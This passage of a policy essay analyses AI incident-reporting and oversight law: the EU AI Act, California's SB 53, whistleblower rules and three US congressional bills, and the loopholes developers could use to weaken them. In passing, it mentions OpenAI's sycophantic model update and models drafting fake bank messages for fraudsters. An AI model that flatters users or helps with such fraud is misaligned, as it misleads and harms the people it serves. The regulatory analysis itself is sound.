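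The EU's AI Act requires the developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the authorities. These include deaths, serious damage to health or property, and violations of fundamental rights. The accompanying code of practice gives deadlines, such as 10 days for a death and 15 days for serious harm to someone's health.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, has a narrower scope. It requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. Such incidents include a loss of control over a model that injures someone, and harm from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.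 Ordinary bank fraud falls outside the law, as would most of the harm described in the cases here. A violation can cost a large developer up to $1 million.

Both laws give a company some reason not to search thoroughly for harm. California's deadline starts when the developer discovers an incident, and a developer that does not search its chats for signs of harm will discover fewer incidents. OpenAI was not yet looking for signs of mental distress when it released its sycophantic update. A rise in reports can mean that a company has begun to look, so a regulator should interpret it with care. The regulator could also require a minimum amount of searching.

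SB 53 also protects some employees who warn about catastrophic dangers or violations of the law, and requires large developers to provide an anonymous way to report them internally. Whistleblowers could provide the evidence missing from most of the cases, such as a message in which someone opposes a safeguard because it would reduce the supply of data. But lax enforcement of a company's own rules is often legal, so an employee who complains only that the threshold for banning fraudsters is too high may have no protection under this law. The company can comply without lowering the threshold, and it can stop managers from writing down their reasons, which leaves whistleblowers without written evidence.

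### The bills before Congress

Members of Congress had made three major proposals on advanced AI by early December 2026, none of which is law: Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

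A developer could pass a test before release with strict filters and loosen them afterwards. The weights would be the same, so a law requiring approval only for new models might not apply. The liability clause in the SAFE AI draft might also miss much ordinary misuse, because it is debatable whether a model has done anything unintended when it writes a fake bank message for a fraudster who asked for one.

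Evaluators inside a company could do more to establish its motive, because they might see both the training records and the discussions about thresholds. But the company could limit them to testing new models and keep them away from the staff who decide which accounts to ban. To prevent this, the law would have to give them access to enforcement decisions and to proposals for stricter safeguards that managers rejected.
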